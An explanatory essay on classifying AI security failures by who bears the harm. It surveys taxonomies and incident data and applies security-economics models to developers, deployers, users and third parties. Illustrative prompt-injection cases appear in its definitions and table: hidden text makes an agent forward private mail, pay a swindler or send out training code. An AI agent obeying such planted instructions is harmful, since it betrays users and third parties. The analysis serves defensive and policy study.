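# Sorting AI security failures by who bears the harm

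## What does it mean to sort AI security failures by who bears the harm?

AI security is the work of protecting AI systems against people who try to make them misbehave, steal them, or get at the information they hold. Most of these systems now run on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to answer input with text, and often with code or commands to other software. Researchers usually classify attacks on these systems by technique, meaning how the attacker gets in and which component fails, but one can also classify them by who is harmed. The same technique can take a person's savings or only waste some of a software company's computing time, and who is harmed strongly influences who will try to prevent it.

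A security failure involves an attacker. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice because of gaps in its training, that is an accident, and accidents belong to the neighbouring field of AI safety and reliability. They matter here mainly because most of the available data on victims mix accidents with attacks.

### Four parties and six attacks

The developer is the company that trains an AI model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The deployer is the business that builds a model into a product or its own operations, such as a bank that uses one to answer customers in its chat service. The user is the person who uses the deployed system. A third party is anyone harmed who has no contract with the developer or deployer and did not choose to use the system, such as a pensioner who gets a phone call in a cloned version of her grandson's voice.

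These are roles, and one company can hold two of them. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so it is both the developer and the deployer. When it sells a bank access to the same models, OpenAI is the developer and the bank is the deployer. A user can be the victim of an attack or the person carrying it out.

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system acts on them. The danger grows when the system is an agent, which can take actions such as sending messages or running code. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Some security catalogues treat jailbreaks as a "direct" form of prompt injection and call the hidden kind "indirect". Keeping the two terms separate makes it easier to identify who bears the harm, because the user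 is the attacker in a jailbreak and often the victim in a prompt injection.

Model extraction means copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers. People call it distillation when those answers are used to train another model. Theft of model weights is more direct, because anyone with a copy of the weights, the numbers produced by training, can run the model without the developer. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the model performs badly in general or misbehaves in response to a chosen trigger. Data leakage happens when a system reveals information it should have kept private, such as a person's details from the training data, another customer's file, or the deployer's confidential instructions.

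### Sorting by technique

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the taxonomy of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. The taxonomy classifies attacks by five things, which do not include the victim: the type of system (predictive, which scores or labels, or generative, which produces content), the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities and access, and the attacker's knowledge.

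Sorting attacks by the attacker's goal comes closest to sorting them by who bears the harm, since a goal names the property of the system that the attacker wants to break, and a breach of privacy must be a breach of somebody's privacy. But the NIST headings do not separate the different parties harmed. For predictive systems, "privacy compromises" include both model extraction, where the developer loses a trade secret, and membership inference, where an outsider works out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. For generative systems, the same heading covers both leaks from users' conversations and the extraction of a deployer's hidden instructions. The headings also overlap, with the index listing prompt injection under four of the five goals for attacks on generative systems and indirect prompt injection under three.

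MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains *ATLAS* (2026), the catalogue that security teams are most likely to have open during an incident. *ATLAS* groups attack techniques under sixteen tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each step, from reconnaissance through initial access to impact. It also labels each technique by maturity, so readers can tell attacks that criminals have used from those that only researchers have demonstrated.

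The third standard reference is a ranking of the ten leading risks for language-model applications by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP published the third version on August 4, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), the list is intended for developers, data scientists and security professionals deciding what to work on first. Prompt injection ranks first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", the risk of giving a model more power to act than its task requires. Lower on the list are supply-chain weaknesses, poisoning, uncontrolled consumption of computing resources, and misinformation.

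Sorting failures by mechanism is very useful to engineers because each repair targets a mechanism. In early 2026 MITRE (2026) investigated attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. The investigators mapped the attacks onto ATLAS techniques, traced how they unfolded, and found what the investigators call chokepoint techniques, which the adversaries relied on. A defender who blocks one chokepoint stops several attacks. A shared list of techniques also lets teams keep pace with attackers. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than ten new mitigations, and a switch to monthly updates.

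Sorting attacks by technique becomes inconsistent when some categories also reflect consequences. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, objects that the NIST taxonomy gives model poisoning three different identifiers, and that two of its entries, indirect prompt injection and "misaligned outputs", describe identical attacks from the standpoint of different objectives. The guide instead sorts eleven attacks by technical method alone, then links each one to its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system. This is tidier and useful to anyone planning a test of a system's defences, but it still describes effects on the system rather than who bears the harm.

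OWASP's ranking has a different weakness. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the method by the security vendor Invicti, explains that a vote among practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight and a collection of 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, carries the rest. The vote and the incidents disagreed sharply in two places. Incident counts alone would have dropped prompt injection from the top ten and placed misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom, near the top. Invicti follows OWASP in attributing the low count for prompt injection to defence, since security teams fight it hard and few clean cases reach the record. That may be right, but the incidents come from public vulnerability databases, where people log software flaws, and someone whose assistant forwarded their private mail to a stranger is unlikely to report it there. The count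 alone can't show whether prompt injection is low because of good defence or because victims don't report it. As Invicti describes the method, neither the vote nor the incident count weighs an entry by who lost or how much.

### Sorting by who is affected

ATLAS covers victims in one entry, "External Harms", which describes attackers using a compromised system to cause damage outside it. The entry divides that damage among the organisation, its users and the general public. Its sub-entries cover financial, reputational, societal and user harm, as well as theft of intellectual property. This is a sensible start, but it is one technique among many, and the other entries do not refer to it systematically.

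*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), starts from incidents but again sorts mainly by cause. It lists six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. The intentional ones are harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems.

*AI Security Map* (Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company KDDI Research, is the fullest attempt to connect attacks to the people they hurt. It has two linked sets of tables. The first covers the information system and lists nine properties it should have, which are confidentiality, integrity, availability and six others such as accuracy and controllability. The second covers the world outside the system and lists twenty elements, such as privacy, medical care and the provider's reputation, along with 36 ways someone can be harmed. The paper assigns each of the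 36 to one of four targets, with twelve for consumers (people or organisations that use AI), thirteen for non-consumers, nine for society and two for providers of AI systems.

The links between failures matter more than the counts. Kato and colleagues trace a prompt injection that first breaks a language model's integrity, so the operator no longer controls the output. The attacker then has the model write disinformation, which sways people who have never used the model. The researchers also point out that outsiders can be harmed without anything breaking. A criminal who uses a model to write malicious software benefits from the model being accurate and available.

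The map has two gaps that limit its use for working out who has a reason to fix what, and Kato and colleagues acknowledge both in general terms. First, its target categories are coarse. By the map's definitions, a bank that buys access to a model and builds a chat service on it is both a consumer (an organisation that uses AI) and a provider (one that supplies a system using AI), while the company that trained the model has no category of its own. Second, the map shows that a harm can occur but not how large it is. It lists two harms for providers and thirteen for non-consumers, but these counts depend on how finely the harms are divided. The two for providers are "reputation" and "financial impact", which the map connects to all nine system properties and which could as easily have been split into ten.

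### A procedure for sorting

Closing those gaps takes a finer list of parties and some notion of quantity. Economists who study security care about where a loss comes to rest, which may be a long way from where it began. So two quantities are needed. The initial loss is what each party suffers when the attack succeeds. The final loss is what each has paid once refunds, contracts, lawsuits and insurance have moved the cost around. A party's harm share is the fraction of the total that it finally pays. The procedure then goes like this:

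1. Name the failure, with its setting. "Prompt injection" is too broad to have a victim; "hidden text in an email makes a personal assistant forward its user's messages" is narrow enough.
2. List everyone who loses, including people who have no account with anybody involved. The attacker's gain does not offset their losses.
3. Estimate each initial loss, in money where possible and otherwise by the number of people and the kind of harm.
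4. Trace who finally pays. For each party, the final loss equals its initial loss, plus what it pays to the others, minus what it receives from them.
5. Divide each final loss by the sum of all of them, and write down the harm shares, which add up to one.

Suppose a travel agency runs a booking assistant on a model rented from a developer. Hidden text on a hotel's web page causes the assistant to send $1,000 of a customer's money to a swindler. The customer initially bears the whole loss. The agency then refunds $600, and its contract with the developer entitles it to a $100 credit. The customer is now out $400, the agency $500 and the developer $100, which gives harm shares of 40%, 50% and 10%. If the agency's staff also spent $200 worth of time on the complaint, the agency has an initial loss of its own. The total rises to $1,200, and the shares become roughly 33%, 58% and 8%.

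The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs can be hard to determine. An insurer that reimburses the agency takes on part of the loss but may recover it later through higher premiums, so who bears the loss depends on when it is measured. Some harm can't be transferred. A court can award money to a girl whose classmates shared a faked nude picture of her, and the payment is a real cost to whoever makes it, but she still bears the humiliation. In such cases it is more honest to describe the initial harm in words beside the amount paid than to combine both in a single figure.

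The cases in the following table are illustrations, not records of actual incidents. The first four use one technique.

| Technique | Case | Main initial loser | What might move the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in an email makes a personal assistant forward the user's private messages | User | Compensation from the deployer, if its terms or the law provide for any |
| Prompt injection | Text in a support request makes a shop's service agent grant refunds that the shop does not owe | Deployer | Fraud insurance; a claim on the developer under contract |
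| Prompt injection | Text in a public code library makes an agent in the developer's own research team send out unreleased training code | Developer | Very little, unless someone catches the thief |
| Prompt injection | Text on a web page makes an agent send fraudulent invoices from its owner's account to strangers | Third party | A bank's refund; a lawsuit against the owner, the deployer or the developer |
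| Model extraction | A rival collects answers in bulk and trains a competing model on them | Developer | A lawsuit for breach of the terms of use |
| Theft of model weights | An intruder copies the weights from the developer's servers | Developer | Insurance, for part of the loss |
| Theft of training data | An intruder copies data that the developer paid people to collect and label | Developer | Insurance, for part of the loss |

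An engineer who sorts by technique sees the first four rows of the table as one problem and the whole table as four. When the rows are sorted by victim, the first four have almost nothing in common, and the third belongs with the last three. MITRE's entry on intellectual property also groups stealing training data, stealing a model by break-in and copying a model through its answers, because in each case someone uses for free what the owner paid for.

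### What the data say about victims

Nobody has yet compiled harm shares for real attacks, but two bodies of evidence each cover part of the question.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of news reports about harm or near-harm involving AI, which its founders modelled on the databases used in aviation to learn from crashes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in the database as of March 2025. They read each incident's description and the database's tags for harmed parties, developed eight groups as they went, and then assigned each incident to every group that applied. Two of them labelled the incidents and checked their labels against each other's.

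The public suffered harm in 39% of incidents, users in 35% and "vulnerable individuals" in 34%. Richards and colleagues use "the public" to mean people going about civic life in ways they cannot opt out of, such as walking down a street, crossing a border or applying for a government benefit, and they also include victims of scams. "Vulnerable" people are those harmed because of a characteristic such as age or poverty, so this category overlaps with all the others. A further group, "participants", were doing something else, such as applying for a job, when an AI system they had not signed up for interfered. Most of the public and many of the participants would be third parties in the four-way division, but some would not, since a hospital patient, for example, may well have a contract with the hospital that runs the system. Employees and organisations are even harder to place. These percentages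 therefore cannot be converted into shares of harm under the four-way division, but they do suggest that people outside the transaction account for a large share of those harmed, at least as large as users do.

The developer and the deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of incidents. In these cases, there is no need to ask which of the two bore the loss, and the distinction that matters is between one company and everyone else. Of these incidents, 68% involved a large technology company, and users were among those harmed in 76% of the incidents where such a company held both roles. Recurring examples are social media feeds that promoted false information and crashes of Tesla cars, of which there were 41. In 9.4% of all incidents, neither the developer nor the deployer was known. Four-fifths of those involved deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people).

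Richards and colleagues also examined responses to the incidents. The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from the responsible developer or deployer, but 97% of them did not meet the database's own definition of an official response. Many instead recorded what parents, legislators or other bystanders did. Richards and colleagues also found what they call tentative evidence that the victim's identity may have affected the response. Microsoft published a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, but opened a formal investigation within a month when a later product harmed an organisation. These incidents were years apart, so the responses could have differed for many other reasons.

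The percentages need careful handling because the database depends on journalists, almost all of them writing in English, and on a few prolific volunteers who submit the stories. This favors surprising incidents over quiet ones. A company whose model weights have been stolen has good reason to keep the theft out of the news, whereas a family that has lost its savings to a cloned voice may look for a reporter, so the data probably understate losses to developers and deployers relative to other groups. The database also mixes accidents with deliberate attacks and records only initial harm. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) put the collection at 1,366 incidents by March 2026 and found that contributors reliably fill in the title, description, date, alleged deployer, implicated system and harmed parties. None of these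 fields records who ultimately bore the loss. Contributors can also add more detailed classifications, including a CSET taxonomy that counts an event as AI harm only if an identifiable entity was harmed, but most do not.

Expert opinion is the other source. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a repeated survey in which participants see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and can revise their own. The study surveyed 272 experts on 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, experts rated the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor on five-point scales. Vulnerability meant how exposed an actor is to the risk and how badly it would suffer. Responsibility combined obligation, ability to act, and causal influence over the harm.

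Users and "affected stakeholders" (members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions) got median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose models typically got 3 or 4, which Saeri and colleagues attribute to liability, reputation and regulatory action, writing that the direct harm falls on others. For responsibility, these developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies got 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, while affected stakeholders mostly got 2 or 3. Saeri and colleagues think this mismatch between vulnerability and responsibility produces misaligned incentives, though they add that aviation and pharmaceuticals have the same gap and bridge it with enforced standards and liability.

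The experts agreed most at the top of the scale. They reached consensus, defined as 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median, on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" judgements but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. The position of developers in the middle of the scale is therefore one of the less settled results.

The study is limited evidence because it reports the opinions of people who study AI risk for a living and can be expected to think it large. Security vulnerabilities are only one of the 24 risks it covers, and others, such as unemployment and environmental harm, involve no attacker. Its ratings of who is "responsible" also combine two judgments. An expert might give a developer a 5 because it ought to act or because only it can, and those reasons call for different policies. The study does add to the incident data, in which Richards and colleagues counted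 who got hurt, because the Delphi panel judged who could have done something about it. Both sources indicate that these are often different people.

### Objections to the scheme

One objection to sorting failures by who bears the harm is that one attack can have many victims, and categories are pointless if every attack belongs in several. Stealing a model's weights harms the developer, and perhaps also the strangers whom the thief attacks using the model without its safeguards. The disinformation example from Kato and colleagues passes through three stages before it reaches the people who believe the lie. Overlap is also common in the incident database, where vulnerable people are often harmed in the same incidents as users or the public.

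Harm shares can represent this, unlike a scheme that assigns each attack a single victim, because they are a list of fractions with one entry for each party harmed. "Main victim", as in the table above, is shorthand for the party with the largest share. It works well when one share is much larger than the others and badly when four parties each bear a quarter. It could also mislead for stolen weights, where the developer's loss is immediate and nearly certain, while the strangers' loss is uncertain and possibly far larger. In that case, it is more honest to record both losses, with the uncertainty, than to name a main victim.

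Another worry is that sorting failures by victim is circular. Who finally pays depends on contracts and the law. If the sorting is meant to help decide what the law should be, it seems to assume its own conclusion. Users bear the loss because the current rules leave it with them, and changing those rules would change how the failure is categorized.

The answer to this objection is to record initial and final losses separately. The travel agency's customer lost $1,000 on the day of the attack, regardless of how a court would rule. Her final loss was $400 under one set of rules. If a rule made the agency refund her in full, she would finally lose nothing and the agency would lose $900, after the developer's credit. Comparing the two outcomes shows the rule's effect, and the comparison isn't circular. The objection is still a little right, because contracts affect even the initial loss. Whether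 a fraudulent payment first comes out of the customer's account or the agency's depends on how the two have arranged their payments. Neither initial nor final losses are enough to settle who ought to pay.

Engineers tend to object instead that knowing who was harmed does not help anyone write the patch, and this objection is the hardest to answer. The AI Security Map supports this objection. For physical, psychological and financial harm to consumers, its countermeasures column gives much the same entry each time, "defensive methods for integrity", which is almost no use to a programmer. The programmer has to turn back to the tables about the system, which list particular attacks and the defences against them.

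Sorting by victim cannot replace sorting by technique, but it shows who stands to gain from a repair, which matters both before and after the engineering. The travel agency's problem has one mechanism and at least three repairs. The developer could train the model to resist hidden instructions, the agency could have the assistant ask for confirmation before it pays anyone, or the customer could check every booking herself. A catalogue of techniques will list all three as mitigations of prompt injection, but each puts the work on a different party. The developer's repair might also protect the customers of every other agency, yet the developer has the least to save by making it, because it bears 10% of this loss while the other two parties bear 40% and 50%.

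## Why does spending on security depend on who pays for failure?

Since about 2000, economists and computer scientists have studied mismatches like the travel agency's on systems much older than language models.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical shortcomings do, contrary to the common view that security comes down to technical measures such as better firewalls and intrusion detection. His first example was cash machine fraud, which varied between countries depending on who had to pay for a disputed withdrawal. He concluded that we should expect trouble wherever the party that can protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails. He later wrote in *The Threat* that when "Alice guards a system and Bob pays the cost of failure ..."

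In *Information Security Economics*, a survey of the field that grew up around this idea, Anderson and Moore claim that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does. Anderson had argued from case histories and did not count failures by cause, so "at least as often" is best read as an experienced engineer's judgement. The mechanisms by which bad incentives cause failures are easier to check.

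### How care and loss come apart

The simplest mechanism is the externality, a cost of one party's choice that falls on someone else. Around 2000, attackers hijacked large numbers of home computers and used them to flood the websites of companies such as Amazon with traffic. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that a computer's owner might happily pay $100 for anti-virus software to protect himself but would hardly pay $1 to stop his machine being used against Amazon or Microsoft. Varian wanted the network operators whose customers' machines sent the traffic to bear the cost of these attacks, because they could press their customers to install protection or supply it themselves. The owner of an AI agent that sends fraudulent invoices to strangers after a prompt injection is in much the same position as the owner of a hijacked computer.

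Moral hazard arises when one party in a relationship is shielded from a loss and takes less care, and the other cannot see how much care it takes. The textbook case is an insured driver, but Anderson and Moore find the same problem in file-sharing networks, where a user can hide whether he is sharing anything. Early academic designs required everyone to store and serve a random selection of other people's files, and few people adopted them. Gnutella and Kazaa, which attracted many users, let them serve only what they had downloaded for themselves. Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics* that Varian also used moral hazard to explain the case of the cash machines, where British banks were shielded from the losses and had grown careless. With AI products, the travel agency cannot easily see how thoroughly the developer tested the model, and the agency's customer cannot see whether the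 agency switched off a confirmation step to make booking faster.

Buyers could solve some of this by paying more for secure products, if they could recognise them. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, worked out what happens when buyers can't judge quality. Suppose used cars are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 2, an owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that. Every car should then be sold, because buyers value it more than its owner does. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of p. Buyers won't pay p for that, nor will they pay more than 2, so no cars sell.

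Security software has a milder form of the same problem. Anderson and Moore point out that if buyers can't tell a good $20 anti-virus product from a poor $10 one, they might as well buy the poor one, and the firm that spent more on quality can't recover the money. They add that software can be worse than a market for lemons, because often even the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is. That seems to fit language models well, since no developer can try every input an attacker might write.

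Independent evaluators could help uninformed buyers, but they have incentives too. Under the Orange Book, an early scheme for rating secure computers, the government evaluated the products it was going to rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory, so the vendor has a reason to look for the one that will ask the fewest questions. Anderson wrote that this approach had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had worked on, though disputed cases are where one would expect to find the failures.

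The rush to market also discourages spending on security. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, it is worth more to each user when others use it too, and customers find it costly to switch. These conditions favour a single dominant firm, so releasing a product early can be worth more than releasing it with few flaws. Anderson called the attitude "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in such markets. Security can also put a new platform at a disadvantage, because the platform has to attract application developers and access controls make their work harder. Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little protection. Windows NT had access controls, but they were often irrelevant because most applications ran with administrator privileges or the equivalent. The argument depends on lock-in, though, and AI developers may not have as much of it as Microsoft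 did, since a business that rents a model can often swap it for a rival's.

In the last mechanism, liability dumping, a firm leaves the risk unchanged but makes someone else bear the loss. Anderson's example is digital signature laws, some of which shifted liability for a forged signature from the bank that built the system and relied on the signature to the person who had supposedly signed. He suspected that security certificates could serve the same purpose. If a customer disputes a signature, a court that sees a certificate may be less willing to order the vendor to hand over the technical documents the customer needs.

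### How much one party will spend

A small model shows how strongly these mechanisms can affect a budget. Let H be the total loss if a security failure happens, counting everyone who loses. Let x be what one party, say a developer, spends on preventing it, and let p(x) be the probability that it happens anyway. More spending lowers p, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The developer finally pays a share s of the loss, its harm share, so it chooses x to minimise

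s·H·p(x) + x

while society as a whole would want to minimise

H·p(x) + x.

To find each minimum, take the derivative with respect to x and set it to zero. Writing p′(x) for the slope of p, which is negative, the two conditions are

−s·H·p′(x) = 1 for the developer, and

−H·p′(x) = 1 for society.

The left side of each equation is the expected loss that one more dollar of spending would prevent. Society should stop spending when the next dollar prevents only a dollar of total loss. The developer stops when the next dollar prevents only a dollar of its own loss, even though that dollar would prevent 1/s dollars of total loss. A developer that bears half the loss (s = 1/2) therefore turns down spending that would save almost $2 for each $1 spent.

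Suppose H is $100 million and p(x) = 0.1·e^(−x/2), with x in millions of dollars, so the chance of failure is 10% with no spending. The developer's condition becomes 5s·e^(−x/2) = 1, which gives x = 2·ln(5s).

| Harm share s | Spending ($m) | Chance of failure | Expected total cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2% | 5.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4% | 5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 6.7% | 7.5 |
| 0.2 or less | 0 | 10% | 10 |

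The total cost is the spending plus the expected loss, whoever pays for that loss. In this example, halving the developer's share of the loss raises the total cost by only about $0.6 million, but the increase is much larger at lower shares.

In the last row, a developer with a share of 0.2 expects to lose $2 million but spends nothing, because reducing that loss would cost at least as much as it saved. In this example, the first dollar spent prevents $5 of expected loss. The developer bears a fifth of that, or $1, so it only breaks even. Every later dollar prevents less, so the developer would lose money on it.

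The cut-off of a fifth depends on the total harm, H. In this example, the developer spends something whenever its own loss, s·H, is above $20 million. The travel agency's developer bore 10% of the harm, so on the same curve it would start to spend once total harm from the flaw, across every product built on its model, passed $200 million. This is one reason to expect more care over a flaw that could hurt thousands of businesses than over one that could hurt a single agency. But a larger H doesn't narrow the gap between what the developer spends and what would be best for society. As long as the developer spends anything, it spends 2·ln(1/s) million dollars too little, or about $1.4 million at a half share.

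Liability dumping fits here because a firm can try to reduce s, the share of the loss it bears. A developer that bears the whole loss has an expected cost of $5.2 million at its best level of spending. If its lawyers can reduce its share to a fifth, its expected cost falls to $2 million, so it would gain by paying them anything less than $3.2 million. Society's cost meanwhile rises from $5.2 million to $10 million, before the lawyers' fees.

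### What a firm's own calculation leaves out

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives the best-known model of how much a firm should spend to protect its information. L is the firm's loss from a breach multiplied by the chance that someone attacks, v is the chance that an attack succeeds without further spending, and S(z, v) is that chance after the firm spends z. The firm should spend until −S′·L = 1, where S′ is the slope of S as z rises, and should spend nothing if the first dollar would reduce its expected loss by no more than a dollar. The harm-share model gives the developer the same condition and cut-off, with s·H in place of L.

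Gordon and Loeb's most quoted result is that, for two broad families of curves, a firm should never spend more than about 37% (1/e) of the loss it would expect if it did nothing. The worked example uses a curve from one of those families. A developer that bears all the harm spends $3.2 million against an expected loss of $10 million, or 32%, which is below the limit. The limit depends on the curves, and Gordon and Loeb left open whether it holds more generally. If each dollar reduced risk by nearly the same amount until no risk was left, a firm could sensibly spend almost the whole expected loss.

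The 37% figure is a share of the firm's own expected loss, because Gordon and Loeb define the loss as the monetary loss to the firm. A firm that bears 30% of the total expected harm and follows the rule perfectly will spend at most about 11% of that total on security, and it will have made no mistake from its own financial standpoint.

They also found that the most vulnerable information may not deserve the most money. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, protecting information is worthwhile only if its vulnerability lies between roughly 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it spending reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. So a party that bears the entire loss may still leave a flaw alone because nobody knows an affordable repair.

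Anderson gives an example of how little security a defender's money can buy. Suppose a program contains a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is about 1%. Anderson says the defender finds 100,000, but that doesn't follow from his other figures. The defender does much better if a single change, such as a new compiler, removes a whole class of bugs.

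### When several parties can defend

Most AI products have a developer, a deployer and a user who could each do something about an attack. What each will do depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three cases with a walled city. In the total effort case, the city's safety depends on the sum of everyone's work on one wall. In the weakest link case, it depends on the lowest stretch of the wall. In the best effort case, which Varian calls "best shot", there are several walls and safety depends only on the highest one.

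Under total effort, a dollar does the same good whoever spends it. If the worked example uses the travel agency's harm shares, 40% for the customer, 50% for the agency and 10% for the developer, the agency has the most at stake and spends $1.8 million, the point where one more dollar would save it exactly a dollar. That extra dollar would save the customer only 80 cents and the developer 20 cents, so neither spends anything. The ideal total is still $3.2 million. Varian also shows that the party with the most at stake may end up doing the work even when one with a smaller stake could do it more cheaply. Under best effort, too, one party spends and the rest free ride.

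With the weakest link, a dollar is wasted unless everyone else matches it. The developer bears only 10% of the loss and wants to spend nothing, so the others spend nothing either and the chance of failure stays at 10%. The problem is the unequal shares. If the three parties each bore a third of the loss, each would be willing to spend about $1 million, the best they could do together, since all three must pay for every improvement. They could also get stuck at a lower level, each waiting for the others, but Varian treats the best of these outcomes as the likely one. Under total effort, three equal parties would spend only about $1 million combined, less than a third of the ideal, so splitting the loss reduces spending even when the shares are equal.

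AI systems contain both cases. A hidden instruction on a hotel's web page has to get past the model's training, then the agency's confirmation step, then the customer's review. If these barriers work independently, the chance of getting past all of them is the product of the chances of getting past each one, so on the curve used here, security depends on total spending. But when several parties hold the same secret, its security depends on whoever guards it worst.

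When some parties find it harder than others to take care, adding parties improves security that depends on total effort but weakens security that depends on the weakest link. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both someone very diligent, who raises the total, and someone very careless, who becomes the weakest link. Anderson and Moore therefore advise software companies to hire more testers, whose efforts add up, and fewer but better programmers, since the most careless one can introduce a vulnerability.

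Security also depends on who acts first. A developer usually releases a model before deployers decide what protection to add. In Varian's analysis of total effort, moving first is always an advantage, because the first mover can do nothing and leave the work to the other party. If the first mover has only a slightly stronger incentive to act than the other party, it will do nothing, and the system will be less reliable than if both had chosen at once. For the highest level of security, Varian advises having the party with the weaker incentive move first.

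In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) study firms whose risk depends on whether others protect themselves. For a wide range of costs and risks, identical firms have two stable outcomes, one where every firm invests in protection and one where none does. To see why, suppose two companies let their AI agents exchange messages, and each would lose $1 million if attackers got in, whether once or more than once. Protection costs $300,000. Without it, a company has a 40% chance of a direct break-in. If the other company is unprotected, there is also a 30% chance that an attacker gets in through that company, and protection does not reduce this risk.

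If the other company is protected, buying protection saves 40% of $1 million, or $400,000, which is more than its price. If the other company is unprotected, there is a 30% chance of losing the money anyway, so protection saves only 70% of $400,000, or $280,000, which is less than its price. When neither buys protection, each expects to lose $580,000, almost twice the price of protection. With five unprotected partners instead of one, the saving drops to about $67,000. Kunreuther and Heal likewise found that in some situations the incentive to invest approaches zero as the number of unprotected parties grows. Neither company gains by buying protection alone, so someone has to persuade them to buy it together.

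### Why don't the victims pay for better security?

If better security is worth more than it costs, the people who would benefit could offer to pay for it. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, made this point with a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, keeping the steer means paying the farmer $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, which he gives up by keeping it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he chooses the same herd. As long as bargaining costs nothing, liability affects who is richer but not how many cattle there are.

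The developer and the victims in the worked example could strike the same bargain. A developer that bears 20% of the loss spends nothing on security, and the victims expect to lose $8 million. If it spent the ideal $3.2 million, it would be $1.6 million worse off and the victims would be $6.4 million better off. Both sides would therefore gain if the victims paid the developer any amount between those two figures to spend the $3.2 million.

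A bank and a developer negotiating a large contract might strike such a deal. But if the victims are a million users, each has only $6.40 to gain, which is too little to justify the time spent negotiating, and each would do better still to let the others pay. Third parties have a worse problem, since a pensioner can't negotiate over a cloned voice before she knows that anyone will call her. Victims who are unaware of the risk, or who can't check whether the developer spent the money, have no reason to make an offer. Coase also pointed out that both sides have to know who is liable before they can bargain.

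Coase thought that economists' usual remedies, making a polluter liable for the damage or taxing it, often gave bad results, because preventing harm to one party harms another and the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. The harm-share model is consistent with this view insofar as its ideal leaves a 2% chance of failure. But it also assumes that the developer should do the spending, when the agency or the customer might be able to prevent the harm for less.

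### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that a firm gets more security by spending more, which is doubtful. In the cash machine comparison, American banks bore more of the fraud losses than European banks, yet they spent less on security and had less fraud because they spent the money better. It is safer to read x as effective care than as the size of a budget.

Reputation can make a firm careful even if the firm pays victims nothing. If a failure would also drive away $30 million of business, the developer with a 20% share has $50 million at stake and spends $1.8 million, the same as one bearing half the loss. If those customers go to a rival, the developer loses but society doesn't, so reputation could in principle make a firm spend too much. Reputation also works only if the public finds out about the failure and blames the right company. Regulators can add a fine to the firm's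 loss, or require a minimum level of care regardless of what the firm stands to lose. Raising fines or damages beyond what the firm can pay adds little incentive.

People who work on security may also care about victims for their own sake. If a developer bore 20% of the losses and its managers counted each dollar of other people's losses as ten cents, it would spend as if it bore 28%, which would raise its spending from zero to about $0.7 million. Anderson thought that the forces behind the design of security systems usually have nothing to do with altruism. His examples were mostly banks, software vendors and government agencies, whereas AI companies employ many people who took the job because they worry about harm. How much influence those people have when a product is due to ship is an empirical question.

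The least realistic assumption in both the harm-share model and Gordon and Loeb's is that the threat stays fixed while the defender decides what to spend. Real attackers look for targets that are worth the effort. Varian briefly sketches a contest in which the outcome depends on each side's ratio of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep him away. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to do as much as it can and the attacker keeps attacking. The second result is hard to take literally, because the side with the weaker incentive spends the most it can. The first is more useful, because it means that a modest extra effort may sometimes end an attack altogether rather than make it slightly less likely to succeed. The attacker may then move on to someone less well defended, in which case the defender's gain is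 partly another party's loss.

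## Has moving the loss to another party improved security before?

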